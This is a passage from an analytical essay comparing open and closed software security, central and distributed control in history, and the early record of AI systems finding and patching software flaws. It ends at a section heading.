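The programmer Eric Raymond wrote in the 1990s that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." *Is Open Source Security a Myth?* (Schryen, 2011) pairs this claim with a question from another writer, Levy, who accepted that the source code was available but asked whether anyone was reading it. Three well-known failures since then suggest that often nobody was, or at least nobody who would report what they found.

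OpenSSL is a free library that websites use to encrypt their traffic. A version released in March 2012 added a feature that let a computer check that another was still connected by sending it a short message to repeat. The sender stated the message's length, and OpenSSL did not check it. An attacker could send a few characters, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever was stored next to them in the server's memory, which might include passwords or the site's private keys. The flaw, later named Heartbleed, went undetected for about two years, until a Google engineer and a Finnish security company found it independently. When they made it public in April 2014, it affected about half a million supposedly secure web servers. A missing length check is a common and fairly simple mistake, but OpenSSL had only one full-time developer. It received about $2,000 a year in donations, though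 some of the world's richest companies depended on it.

Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, took much longer to come to light. Log4j is a free component that Java programs use to record events, such as failed logins. In 2013 its volunteer maintainers added a feature that looked up certain text elsewhere, including on remote servers. If an attacker could get a program to record a specially written line of text, for instance by typing it into a chat box, the program might fetch and run the attacker's code. An engineer at Alibaba reported the flaw privately in November 2021, and it became public in December. By then Log4j was inside so many products that many organisations couldn't say whether they were using it. The fix was free and public, but somebody had to find and update each copy. A US government review board concluded in 2022 that vulnerable copies would remain in use for perhaps a decade or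 longer.

In the xz case, the danger came from a contributor. xz is a set of free compression tools included in most versions of Linux. One unpaid volunteer had maintained it for years. From 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan sent useful improvements, while other accounts, which may well have belonged to the same people, pressed the tired maintainer to accept help. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and in February 2024 released a version containing a hidden backdoor. It would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on many Linux servers through their remote-login program.

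Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, caught the backdoor about five weeks later, before it had spread much beyond test versions of Linux. He was measuring a database's performance, not reviewing code for security, when he noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer than they should, and he traced the delay to xz. The backdoor's author had put part of it only in the packaged files that Linux distributors download, so even a diligent reader of the public code repository would not have seen everything that people were installing.

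Supporters of openness can fairly reply that Freund could trace the delay because he could read the code. An outsider who noticed a slow login in a closed product would probably have only reported it. Closed software has also had backdoors. In 2020 attackers placed one in network software from the American company SolarWinds, and it reached thousands of customers and went unnoticed for months. The xz attack therefore does not show that closed software is better protected from infiltration. It does show that a determined attacker may be more patient than a tired volunteer, and that opening a project to contributors carries a risk that publishing its code alone does not.

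### Why openness might make no difference

Adding more cases to these two lists will not alone settle the question. In 2002 Ross Anderson tried to answer it with a model in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*. He used the theory of reliability growth, which describes how software improves as people test it and fix the faults they find.

Suppose that each hour of random testing has a small chance εᵢ of exposing flaw i. After t hours, the chance that nobody has found that flaw is about e^(−εᵢt). The rate at which the remaining flaws turn up is then

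E(t) = Σ εᵢ e^(−εᵢt) ≈ K/t

where K depends on how good the code was to begin with. (Anderson's main text leaves out the first εᵢ, but the derivation in his later paper includes it.) Testers find the easy flaws early, and the very hard ones hardly ever cause trouble, so at any moment most of the danger comes from flaws that take roughly t hours to find. If flaws are spread fairly evenly across the scale from easy to hard, with about as many that take 100 to 1,000 hours as take 1,000 to 10,000, the sum falls in proportion to 1/t. Improvement is slow. To get a program that runs for 100,000 hours between failures, people need to test it for at least about that long.

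Now suppose that hiding the source code makes every flaw λ times harder to find. Each εᵢ becomes εᵢ/λ, and

E(t) ≈ (1/λ) × K/(t/λ) = K/t

so λ cancels. For example, let K be 1, and let defenders test an open program for 10,000 hours. An attacker, who can also read the code, will need about 10,000 hours to find something they missed. If the program is closed and λ is 4, the defenders' 10,000 hours do only as much good as 2,500 hours did before. The program is left with easier flaws in it, which an attacker who had the code could find in about 2,500 hours. But the attacker doesn't have the code either, works at a quarter of the speed, and again needs 10,000 hours.

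The result in Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* surprised many people, and some took it to mean that open systems are never better than closed ones. Anderson compared it to a theorem in economics which holds that, under ideal conditions, different kinds of auction raise the same amount of money. In practice, governments that sold radio spectrum under slightly different rules raised hugely different sums. Such a theorem is useful because people can look for the causes of these differences where its assumptions fail. Anderson's result assumes that there are many flaws, that they are independent and follow the same statistical distribution, that people find them at random, and that somebody repairs each one as soon as it is found.

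It also assumes that defenders and attackers face the same difficulty. A company that keeps its code private can still read it. If its staff did all 10,000 hours of testing with the code in front of them, an attacker without it would need 40,000 hours. Anderson thought this advantage would soon disappear, because a popular program might have a few dozen staff testers and tens of thousands of outside users who could report problems but not see the code. This was reasonable for the commercial software of 2002, but it is less convincing for a company that does most of the searching for flaws itself, perhaps with AI tools that can read its private code. Such a company may have a real reason to keep its code closed.

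In a later paper, Anderson describes many other ways the balance can shift. Some favour openness. Programmers may take more care when strangers will read their work, which lowers K. Vendors often leave reported flaws unfixed until publicity forces them to act, and one company used up a nine-month grace period arguing about which department was to blame. Other changes favour attackers. Volunteers mostly repair whatever annoys them, so a hostile government may be the only one to look closely at a dull but important device driver. New code brings new flaws, which may cancel out the gains from repairing old ones.

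Delay in installing patches matters a lot. Anderson noted that most network attacks used flaws that were already public and had a patch, because people had not installed it. With Log4Shell, defenders who had the patch but didn't know they needed it were in much the same position as defenders who had no patch.

Flaws can also be related. Banks used special processors to protect cash-machine PINs for about 20 years, and these attracted little attention outside the payments industry. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others quickly found many more, and the protection became largely ineffective. Obscurity had let a whole family of flaws build up because the people with the skill to find them had not been looking, whereas under the simple model it should have made no long-run difference. Still, the banks got 20 fairly quiet years, which someone who cares only about the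 next few years could reasonably count as a success for secrecy.

Anderson offered one rough comparison in favour of open software. Windows and Linux each had about fifty reported security flaws a year, but Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users, so under the model it should have been 10 to 20 times more reliable. He guessed that Linux had made up the difference through better code and more effective testing. This is weak evidence, because reported flaws are a poor measure of the flaws that remain. A program that nobody examines has no reported flaws, however many it contains.

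### The lone attacker

A year before the symmetry result, Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* gave an example in which the defender does far worse. Suppose Windows 2000 has a million flaws, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army, has a day job and can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian, who protects the British Army's computers, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and help from allied governments, which give him ten million hours of testing a year.

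There are so many flaws that Paddy can expect to find one every 1,000 hours, or one a year. Anderson wrote that Brian would find 100,000 in the same year and so have a 10% chance of having found Paddy's. The arithmetic is off by a factor of ten:

10,000,000 hours × 1,000,000 flaws / 1,000,000,000 hours per flaw = 10,000

Brian finds 10,000 flaws, or 1% of the total, so there is a 99% chance that he has missed Paddy's. Anderson also wrote that Brian would find it after ten years, but with the correct figure he has only about a 10% chance of having found it by then, and would need roughly 70 years for an even chance. After ten years Paddy would have about ten flaws, and Brian would probably know of just one of them. Anderson's mistake therefore led him to understate his conclusion, because even a defender with 10,000 times the attacker's resources hardly slows the attacker down.

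This is consistent with the symmetry result because the two examples assume different kinds of flaws. In the reliability model, some flaws are easier to find than others, so both sides tend to find the same easy ones first, and the defender fixes many of the flaws the attacker would use. In this example, there are a great many flaws and all are equally hard to find, so Brian and Paddy almost never find the same one. If opening such a program made every flaw four times easier for both to find, Brian would find about 4% of the flaws in a year, but Paddy would find four flaws and nearly all of them would still work, giving him almost four times as many working flaws as before. This matches Garfinkel and Dafoe's finding that more searching by both sides helps attackers until defenders have found a large share of the flaws.

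Anderson considered several things that could help Brian. If only 1% of the flaws matter for security, Paddy needs about 100 helpers, which makes his task harder but still feasible. Brian gains much more if one change can remove a whole class of flaws than if he repairs them one at a time. Anderson suggested that half the critical flaws might be of one type, which a better compiler (the program that translates code into a form computers can run) could eliminate. Brian could also make the critical part of the system small enough to check completely, though software companies had little reason to build it that way. These remedies all change the software, and adding more readers, whether employees or volunteers, would not be enough.

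### What researchers have measured

If finding and repairing flaws does any lasting good, reports of new flaws in the same code should become rarer. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla looked for this decline in public data in 2004 and could not rule out that the rate of discovery stays constant for years. If there are so many flaws that repairs barely reduce their number, announcing one may do net harm, because updated software is hardly any safer while software that nobody has updated becomes easy to attack.

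In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) studied reported security flaws in OpenBSD, an open-source operating system whose developers put unusual effort into security. They covered fifteen versions over seven and a half years and traced each flaw to the version where it first appeared. Code unchanged since the start of the study made up 61% of the final system, and 62% of the reported flaws predated the study, so the old code contributed almost exactly its share. People reported these old flaws less often over time, and the statistical evidence for this decline was strong. But half of the old flaws took at least 2.6 years to find, even though the project was actively looking for them. In code added or altered later, Ozment and Schechter found at most 0.033 reported flaws per thousand lines, or about one in 30,000 lines, though they expected the number to rise as people found more.

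In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and added nine years of data on Firefox, an open-source web browser. They concluded that both programs had become less vulnerable, but that today's developers don't necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors. The findings are encouraging for patient maintenance and repair, but they aren't evidence for openness in particular, because neither study included a closed program for comparison, and reports can also fall because fewer people are looking.

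Schryen compared 17 widely used programs, some open and some closed, using the US government's database of published flaws and a new collection of data on repairs. He found no significant difference between open and closed programs in how flaws were disclosed or how the makers repaired them. With 17 programs, he could easily have missed a moderate difference. Public databases may also make closed software look safer than it is, since a company can quietly repair flaws that its own staff find. Still, if openness alone made software much safer, a comparison like this would probably show some sign of it.

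Sam Ransbotham studied attacks rather than flaws. His 2010 study used about 400 million alerts from intrusion detection systems, recorded over two years at 960 clients of a security company, and compared attacks on open and closed products. LinuxInsider reported that attempts to exploit flaws began about three days sooner in open-source products. A plausible reason is that an attacker who can read both the code and the repair can see exactly what was wrong. The three-day difference is a small disadvantage for a company that updates its software overnight, and it hardly matters to the owners of forgotten copies of Log4j, who would have updated late anyway.

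Anderson suggested a better test, following a program that has split into an open version and a closed one. Both would start with the same flaws, so later differences would be easier to attribute to openness. But different people would work on each version, and who they are may matter more than whether the code is public.

The history therefore supports part of what Howard and Zuckerberg say. A secret design is a poor foundation for security because it tends to leak, and until it does, users can't tell whether it is sound. But publishing a design doesn't ensure that people will examine it. Rival teams of cryptographers competed to break AES, while OpenSSL had one full-time developer. After Heartbleed, about a dozen large technology companies agreed to fund OpenSSL and some other neglected projects. Ten years later, xz still depended on an unpaid volunteer, whom the attacker approached with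 an offer of help.

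## Distributed and central control outside computing

People who think distributed arrangements are safer than central control point to planned economies, famines and hidden accidents, where a central authority lacked information that others had, or kept information from people who needed it. But governments got rid of smallpox, began to repair the ozone layer and slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by agreeing on common rules, and sometimes by denying people access. Useful questions for comparing these cases are who knew about the problem, who could act on it, and how anybody found and corrected mistakes.

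### Prices and plans

The classic argument for leaving decisions to many separate people comes from economics. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that the hard part of running an economy is using knowledge that nobody has in full. A shipper knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, and a manager knows which machine is idle. To turn such facts into statistics, a planning board has to lump together things that differ in place and quality, and the statistics arrive too late to act on. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" should decide.

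Hayek saw that local knowledge was not enough, because the man on the spot also needs to know how his choices fit with everyone else's. Prices convey this information. If a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price rises and thousands of manufacturers use less tin without knowing what caused the rise.

He also granted that a group of well-chosen experts may command scientific knowledge better than scattered individuals do, although somebody still has to choose the experts. This concession matters for safety, where the missing knowledge is often scientific. Prices also leave out harm to people who are neither buying nor selling. Someone who bought a refrigerator in 1970 paid nothing for the damage its coolant would do to the ozone layer, and no shipper could have noticed that damage.

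The Soviet Union tried central planning for about sixty years. Gregory and Harrison (2005), in *Allocation under Dictatorship*, surveyed research in the archives that opened after 1991 and described a problem beyond Hayek's. Local knowledge was hard to collect, and the people who had it also hid it. Ministries withheld information from Gosplan, the state planning agency, sometimes on grounds of national security. They offered Gosplan modest targets while quietly setting tougher ones for their own factories. In the ministries' archives, researchers found only one finalised annual plan, for light industry in 1939. The rest were drafts that almost any superior could change, and in 1946 the minister for aviation complained that "it is better to have one plan than to change it twenty times."

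Fear of blame made this worse. Officials passed even trivial matters upward so that they could not be punished for making the wrong decision. One Politburo meeting in March 1932 had 171 items on its agenda, and Stalin spent about 1,700 hours in official meetings in 1934. Factories coped partly through unauthorised trades with each other, including at least one barter of a suitcase full of cigarettes. These trades limited the damage from the dictatorship's mistakes.

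The Soviet economy had successes as well as failures. Harrison (2017), in *The Soviet Economy, 1917-1991*, found that Russian output per head was at the world average in 1913, stood 40 to 50% above it for much of the Cold War, and fell back afterwards. The Soviet Union overtook the United States around 1970 on an index that combines population, heavy industry, energy use and military strength. Harrison argues that Soviet leaders wanted national power more than productivity, and they achieved it. The country also did well against infectious disease. Male life expectancy at birth rose from under 30 in 1897 to over 60 in 1959. But a 40-year-old Russian man in 1989 could expect to live no longer than a man of the same age a century earlier. Central orders may work better for providing clean water and vaccination than for preventing heart disease.

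Decline was also slow to appear. Harrison's earlier study, *Trends in Soviet Labour Productivity, 1928–1985*, found no clear evidence that the trend worsened before the 1970s. *New Russian Economic History*, by Zhuravskaya, Guriev and Markevich, reports that people's height and weight grew quickly after the war and then stagnated in the 1970s and 1980s. Dismantling the system did not help at first. Harrison's *Are command economies unstable?* (2001) put the fall in output per head between 1989 and 1992 at about 40%. Managers no longer had a plan, and working markets had not yet replaced it.

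The worst harm under Soviet central control came from the concentration of power itself. Zhuravskaya and colleagues count about 19.7 million victims of political executions, political imprisonment, deportations and famines under Stalin. These people died or suffered because nobody could make him stop. That is a stronger argument for dividing power than the inefficiency of central planning, which caused lesser harms such as queues for shoes.

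### Famine and the press

Between 1958 and 1961, the Chinese government's Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise and collectivise rapidly, led to the deadliest famine on record. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, give a range of 16.5 to 45 million deaths. They found that rural people had kept enough grain on average to avoid a severe famine, and that rural death rates were higher in places that grew more food per head, which was not the case in normal years.

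They attribute this to how the state collected grain. It took a larger share of the expected harvest from more productive regions, and it did not reduce the amount when the actual harvest was poor. In an invented example, officials expect one region to grow 300 kg per person and take 100, and expect another to grow 220 and take 20. If both harvests come in 30% low, the first region grows 210 kg per person and keeps 110, while the second grows 154 and keeps 134. If each person needs 120 kg to live, the two regions have just enough between them, but people in the more productive region starve because the amounts taken were fixed in advance.

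The government did not know how severe the famine was because local officials had sent up overly optimistic reports. According to an article in the Los Angeles Times (1998), the authorities believed near the peak of the famine that they had 100 million tonnes more grain than they did.

The economist Amartya Sen (1997) argued that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent, democratic country with a relatively free press. Newspapers report hunger that officials would rather hide, and a government that faces elections has a reason to respond. Sen developed the argument in *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999), with India as his main comparison. ThePrint notes that famines recurred in India under British rule until the Bengal famine of 1943 and ended with democracy, while in China disastrous policies continued for three years with no opposition party or free newspaper to press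 for a change.

Critics have looked for exceptions to Sen's rule. Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003), in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, proposed the 1966–67 famine in the Indian state of Bihar. Officials counted starvation deaths in the low thousands, and how many more people died is disputed. A post on the blog Crooked Timber (2005) suggested Zimbabwe as a test, because Robert Mugabe's party could lose local elections and the newspapers, though harassed, would have reported a famine. Whether a case is an exception depends largely on what counts as "substantial", "democratic" and "relatively free". If Sen's supporters reclassify every country that seems to break the rule, no evidence can disprove it and we learn little from it. Still, nobody has found a famine in a democracy on anything like the scale of China's.

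Sen recognised that newspapers, which report sudden catastrophes well, are bad at reporting children who are always a little underfed. In 1989 he and Jean Drèze calculated that, because India's ordinary death rate was higher than China's, India had more extra deaths every eight years or so than the Chinese famine had caused. His argument also supports openness more than decentralisation, since governments ran India's famine relief and moved much of the grain.

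### Sverdlovsk and Covid

In early April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and at least 66 people died. Officials blamed contaminated meat. Local doctors took more than a week to recognise anthrax, while the soldiers who ran the laboratory told them nothing about its work. The KGB confiscated hospital records, but two pathologists hid tissue samples and notes.

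Secrecy prevented an immediate warning, which might well have saved many of the victims. Antibiotics can prevent anthrax after a person has breathed in the spores, and some victims did not fall ill for several weeks. The false story about meat also seemed plausible to outsiders, including Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, who heard it from Soviet doctors in the 1980s. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible. Meselson then took a team to the city and mapped where the victims had been on the day the spores were probably released. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and animals had died along the same line as far as 50 km away.

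The Soviet Union had already joined a treaty banning biological weapons, but the treaty provided for no inspections. Sverdlovsk is evidence against both secret authority and rules that nobody can check. It is a poor argument for complete openness because, although residents needed to know about the accident, publishing how the laboratory prepared its spores would have put more people in danger.

Covid, Buterin's own example of a dangerous centre, is a less clear case because its origin is still unresolved. In 2023 Buterin wrote only that it "may or may not have leaked from a lab". A World Health Organization advisory group concluded in June 2025 that most of the available evidence favoured a jump from animals, but it could not rule out a laboratory leak without data that China had not shared. The CIA had leaned towards a laboratory origin earlier that year, with low confidence.

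The WHO's mistake about airborne spread is well documented, though Buterin exaggerates slightly when he says it lasted for years. In March 2020 the organisation denied that Covid was airborne. More than 200 scientists publicly challenged its position that July, which they could do because no one controlled what they published. An open system is supposed to correct its central authority in this way. Although weeks mattered in the pandemic, the correction still took well over a year, and the WHO did not begin using the word "airborne" plainly on its website until December 2021.

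### A network without a centre

In the early 1960s Paul Baran, an engineer at the American research institute RAND, studied how military communications could survive a nuclear attack. In a star-shaped network, every message passes through a hub, so one bomb on the hub cuts off every station from the others. *On Distributed Communications* (Baran, 1964) compared this design with a grid in which each station connects to its neighbours. Baran simulated attacks on an array of 324 stations and counted how many both survived and could still reach the largest connected group.

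The grid needed only three or four times the minimum number of links required to join all the stations to withstand very heavy attacks and lose almost nothing beyond the stations destroyed. Even links that were out of order half the time did little harm if the stations were working. But past a certain level of attack the network broke up quickly, so an engineer who looked only at moderate damage would have had little warning.

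Extra links alone were not enough. When Baran gave each pair of stations three fixed routes, the network lost much of its capacity even if its parts were only slightly unreliable. It did far better when each station could choose a new route based on the traffic it had recently observed. This resembles Hayek's argument. Like Hayek's manufacturers, the stations also needed something in common, and Baran proposed that every message travel in blocks of one standard format, perhaps 1,024 bits long.

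Baran published most of the work openly. He later explained that the United States would be safer if the Soviet Union also had communications that could survive a first strike, which closely resembles the reasoning behind d/acc. But the Air Force never built his network, so the evidence that it would have survived an attack comes only from calculations. His model also assumes that a destroyed station goes silent and does not send false messages or damage its neighbours. Where harm can travel, as in an epidemic, the links that keep a network working also help to spread the harm.

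### Smallpox, ozone and the bomb

The Soviet Union proposed a worldwide smallpox eradication programme in 1958 and donated huge amounts of vaccine. In 1967, when smallpox still infected perhaps 10 to 15 million people a year and killed about 2 million, the WHO began a much more intensive campaign. At first countries tried to vaccinate nearly everyone. Then teams in Nigeria, short of vaccine, discovered that they could stop outbreaks by finding each case quickly and vaccinating the people around the patient.

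This made local knowledge essential. Villagers knew who was ill, and workers went from house to house with pictures of the rash and offered rewards for reports. The centre tested vaccine, much of which had been too weak, and moved staff and supplies to outbreaks. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977. Uncoordinated, purely voluntary national efforts would probably have failed, because the virus could have spread again from any country that still had it. The campaign also infringed on people's liberty, as some teams in South Asia vaccinated people by force.

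After a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died in 1978 of smallpox that had apparently escaped from a university laboratory, governments persuaded laboratories to destroy their samples of the virus or hand them over. Eventually only two official collections were left, one in the United States and one in Russia. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, later said that the programme had produced smallpox as a weapon, which would mean that one of the two official holders could not be trusted.

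Buterin cites the ozone layer as a case where deliberate direction succeeded and profit alone would not have. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy ozone. In 1985 a small British team using ground instruments reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. A NASA satellite had also recorded the loss, but NASA's analysts had at first suspected errors in the data. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. It set timetables for cutting CFC production, restricted trade with countries that didn't join, and later provided money to help poorer countries switch to substitutes.

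Few people dispute these facts, but the case is awkward for a programme that distrusts central control. Independent scientists found the danger, and then governments bound everyone to one set of rules. Independent science and shared rules worked together again after 2012. Scientists monitoring the atmosphere found that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, were rising although countries had reported almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the rise to eastern China, the Chinese government acted, and emissions fell. It also helped that only a few companies made most of the world's CFCs and could develop substitutes.

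Buterin's essay contains a similar case that gets less attention, London's killer smog of 1952. The smog came largely from household coal fires, and the air had been even dirtier in the late nineteenth century. Millions of households had each made a sensible decision about keeping warm, without orders from any central planner, and Parliament had to restrict what they burned.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case for restricting access. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries promised not to build a bomb and accepted inspections, while five kept theirs and promised to work towards disarmament. Basic knowledge of bomb design has spread widely, but enriching uranium or separating plutonium takes large plants and unusual equipment, which inspectors and exporters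 can watch. The treaty is only part of the reason so few countries have the bomb, since many others were protected by an ally's weapons or never wanted their own. Iraq hid a programme from inspectors until 1991, and North Korea left the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. Despite these failures and the treaty's unequal terms, few people would prefer a world without restrictions.

### Aviation

Air travel combines open reporting with strong authority. In 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood an approach to Dulles airport near Washington and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. About six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

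In 1976 the United States set up a confidential reporting system for aviation incidents. NASA runs it because pilots would hesitate to confess to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can take away their licences. Staff remove names and publish the lessons, and pilots get some protection from penalties for honest mistakes. Separate investigators publish detailed accounts of crashes. These lessons would achieve much less if airlines could ignore them, so it matters that the FAA can order repairs or ground an aircraft. Arnold Barnett of MIT and a colleague calculated that passengers' risk of death fell from about one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Better engines, radar and training account for part of that fall, and no one can say exactly how much the reports contributed.

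The Boeing 737 MAX showed how a strong regulator can fail. The FAA had left much of the safety assessment to Boeing employees, and it let the aircraft keep flying after a crash in October 2018, although its analysts expected more crashes without a fix. A second crash in March 2019 brought the deaths to 346. China's regulator grounded the plane the next day and many other regulators followed, but the FAA didn't ground it until three days after the crash. Passengers were safer because there was more than one regulator, each with the power to ban the plane from its own airspace.

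### How people choose the cases

The usual list of examples favouring distributed control compares the worst dictatorships with well-run democracies, which also differ in wealth, law and much else. Comparing India with China, or two airlines before and after they introduced a reporting system, is better but still imperfect. A supporter of central control could compile an equally persuasive list from smallpox, ozone and nuclear weapons.

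Failures also differ in how easily people remember them. A central failure often has a date and a culprit, as the Great Leap Forward does. Dispersed failures, such as coal smoke and chronic hunger, can kill people for generations without anyone calling them an event. But secrecy can hide central failures. Soviet officials concealed famines for decades and may have concealed other accidents that are still unknown. Nobody knows whether memorability or secrecy biases the historical record more.

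A further confusion comes from treating openness, distribution and decentralised control as one thing. The cases combine them in almost every way.

| Case | Can outsiders inspect it? | Are the working parts spread out? | Do many parties hold authority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market prices | Prices yes, companies' plans mostly no | Yes | Yes |
| Famine relief in India | Yes, through press and parliament | Partly | Partly |
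| Baran's network | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Smallpox eradication | Mostly | Yes | Governments consented to one method |
| Montreal Protocol | Yes | Yes, in monitoring | Governments agreed on one set of rules |
| Non-proliferation | Inspections partly, weapon designs no | Partly | Very unequally |
| Aviation | Yes, for accidents and incidents | Yes | One regulator in each country |

Of these, only market prices work mainly through decentralised control, and markets usually depend on a state to enforce contracts. The evidence for making failures public is stronger than the evidence for removing central authority.

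Choosing better cases cannot remove one further bias, because every case comes from a world that survived. If 100 civilisations adopted an arrangement with a 1% chance of destroying them, and another 100 adopted one with a 50% chance, about 99 and 50 would survive. Historians in all the surviving civilisations could truthfully write that their arrangement had never ended civilisation. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom called this effect the "anthropic shadow" in 2010. Lesser disasters and near misses still provide evidence, and some of it is worrying. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, by several accounts, the captain of a Soviet submarine wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. The bias affects the record of central control as much as that of distribution, so the long success of non-proliferation deserves the same caution.

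### Five conditions

Openness and distribution seem to have made people safer when five conditions held. The list is an interpretation of the cases above and the earlier software cases. No historian has tested it, and the conditions overlap too much to tell which are essential.

*Failures were survivable.* When a company misjudges the demand for tin and goes bankrupt, its rivals learn from the mistake. After an air crash, investigators can study the wreckage and designers can change the next aircraft. Trial and error works only if someone survives to learn from the error, which is why few governments wanted to test how many nuclear powers the world could hold.

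*Failures were visible* to people who had a reason to respond. Indian newspapers could photograph a famine, and American pilots could report a near miss without losing their licences. At Sverdlovsk, the only people who knew immediately had strong reasons to stay silent. Where the harm was slow or far away, someone had to measure it, as the British team did in Antarctica.

It also mattered whether *repairs spread faster than harm*. Smallpox vaccine can still protect a person in the first few days after exposure, so a team that arrived quickly could contain an outbreak. The fix for Log4Shell was ready almost at once but reached many computers slowly, and attackers exploited the delay. China's government took three years to abandon policies that could starve a village in one winter.

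In the successful cases, no participant could overpower the rest. A large airline can lobby a regulator but cannot arrest the investigators. Stalin, by contrast, could have a planner shot for an unwelcome forecast, and after that, dispersed knowledge was of little use because nobody dared to pass it on. A central authority often prevents such domination, as courts do when they stop one company from seizing another's factory.

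Finally, *defenders could understand the threat*. A villager could recognise smallpox from a picture on a card, so millions of people could help look for it. By contrast, doctors in Sverdlovsk at first mistook inhaled anthrax for pneumonia, and before 1974 any number of people could have watched the ozone layer without knowing that their spray cans endangered it.

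## Defending software when AI can attack it

Software is the first of Buterin's domains in which AI has become good at both attack and defence. It is therefore an early test of the d/acc forecast, especially of whether repairs can still spread faster than harm.

A software flaw passes through several stages before it stops being dangerous. Somebody finds it, checks that it is real and reports it to the people who maintain the software. They write and release a repair, or patch, and everyone who runs the software must then install it. To give users time to update, finders by convention wait 90 days before publishing the details, or about 45 days after a patch comes out if that happens sooner. AI has sped up some of these stages far more than others.

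### Finding and repairing

The best controlled evidence comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. *SoK* (2026), a scholarly review of the contest, describes its task as building systems that find and patch flaws in real C and Java programs without human help. For the final in August 2025, the organisers planted flaws in the programs, so they knew what there was to find. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the finalists' systems together found 54 of 70 planted flaws and patched 43. Patches took 45 minutes on average, and each successful task cost about $152. DARPA also published rates of 86% found and 68% patched, which would match these counts if seven of the 70 flaws did not qualify. At the semi-final a year earlier, the rates were 37% and 25%.

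The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, 6 in C programs and 12 in Java, and supplied 11 patches for them, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. All 11 patches were for Java. Six flaws are too few to prove much, but a weakness in patching C would matter because the Linux kernel and a lot of other old and important software are written in it. DARPA then offered the seven finalists bonuses for finding and fixing flaws in important open-source software. By March 2026 they had found 83, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

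The numbers soon became much larger. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was unwilling to release publicly, to search their own software for flaws. It also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, shows how the number of serious flaws shrank from stage to stage.

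| Stage in the open-source search | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Model rated them high or critical | 6,202 |
| People had checked them | 1,752 |
| Checkers agreed they were real | 1,587 |
| Checkers agreed they were also high or critical | 1,094 |
| Maintainers had received a report (some without a check) | 530 |
| Maintainers had patched them | 75 |

Maintainers had patched about 14% of the serious flaws they knew about. Anthropic expected more patches soon, because most of the 90 days remained, but it admitted that it was adding work for people who already had too much. Serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies using Claude Opus 4.7, an ordinary public model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were repairing their own code. Anyone can search an open project for flaws, but someone with authority over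 the project has to accept the repair, and that person is often an unpaid volunteer.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found the low number of patches suspicious. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic would not release the details needed to check. Garrity (2026), who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data about software flaws, looked again after about five months in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. By then Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings of all severities, but its public ledger listed 2,736 and marked only 202 as fixed. Its dashboard listed 421 fixes, which is still less than 2% of the claimed findings.

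Garrity doubted Anthropic's claim that over 91% of the findings it had checked were real, because the ledger had more withdrawn and duplicate findings than fixed ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since withdrawn findings made up only 9% of the ledger and most of the others were still waiting to be fixed. His figures on severity are a stronger criticism. Among the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. Some of the backlog may therefore be flaws that a busy maintainer can sensibly leave for later.

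OpenAI tried to shorten the queue by sending patches with its reports. In November 2026 it introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a version of its flagship model GPT-6 Astra trained further for security work. The model reproduced about 1,700 flaws in the Linux kernel and produced working attacks for 948 of them, compared with 166 for an earlier OpenAI model using the same testing system. OpenAI sent the maintainers 304 critical findings with candidate patches and was still working on other fixes, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) puts the cost of the search at $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per working attack. It also relays a claim that the owners had already patched everything, which is hard to reconcile with fixes still being in progress.

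Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote on 8 November that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, which he said "sounds lovely if true", according to ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel*. If he is right, Linux developers have begun to catch up with the flaws being found. But Linux has far more paid developers than most open-source software, so smaller projects may not be catching up.

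### The race to install

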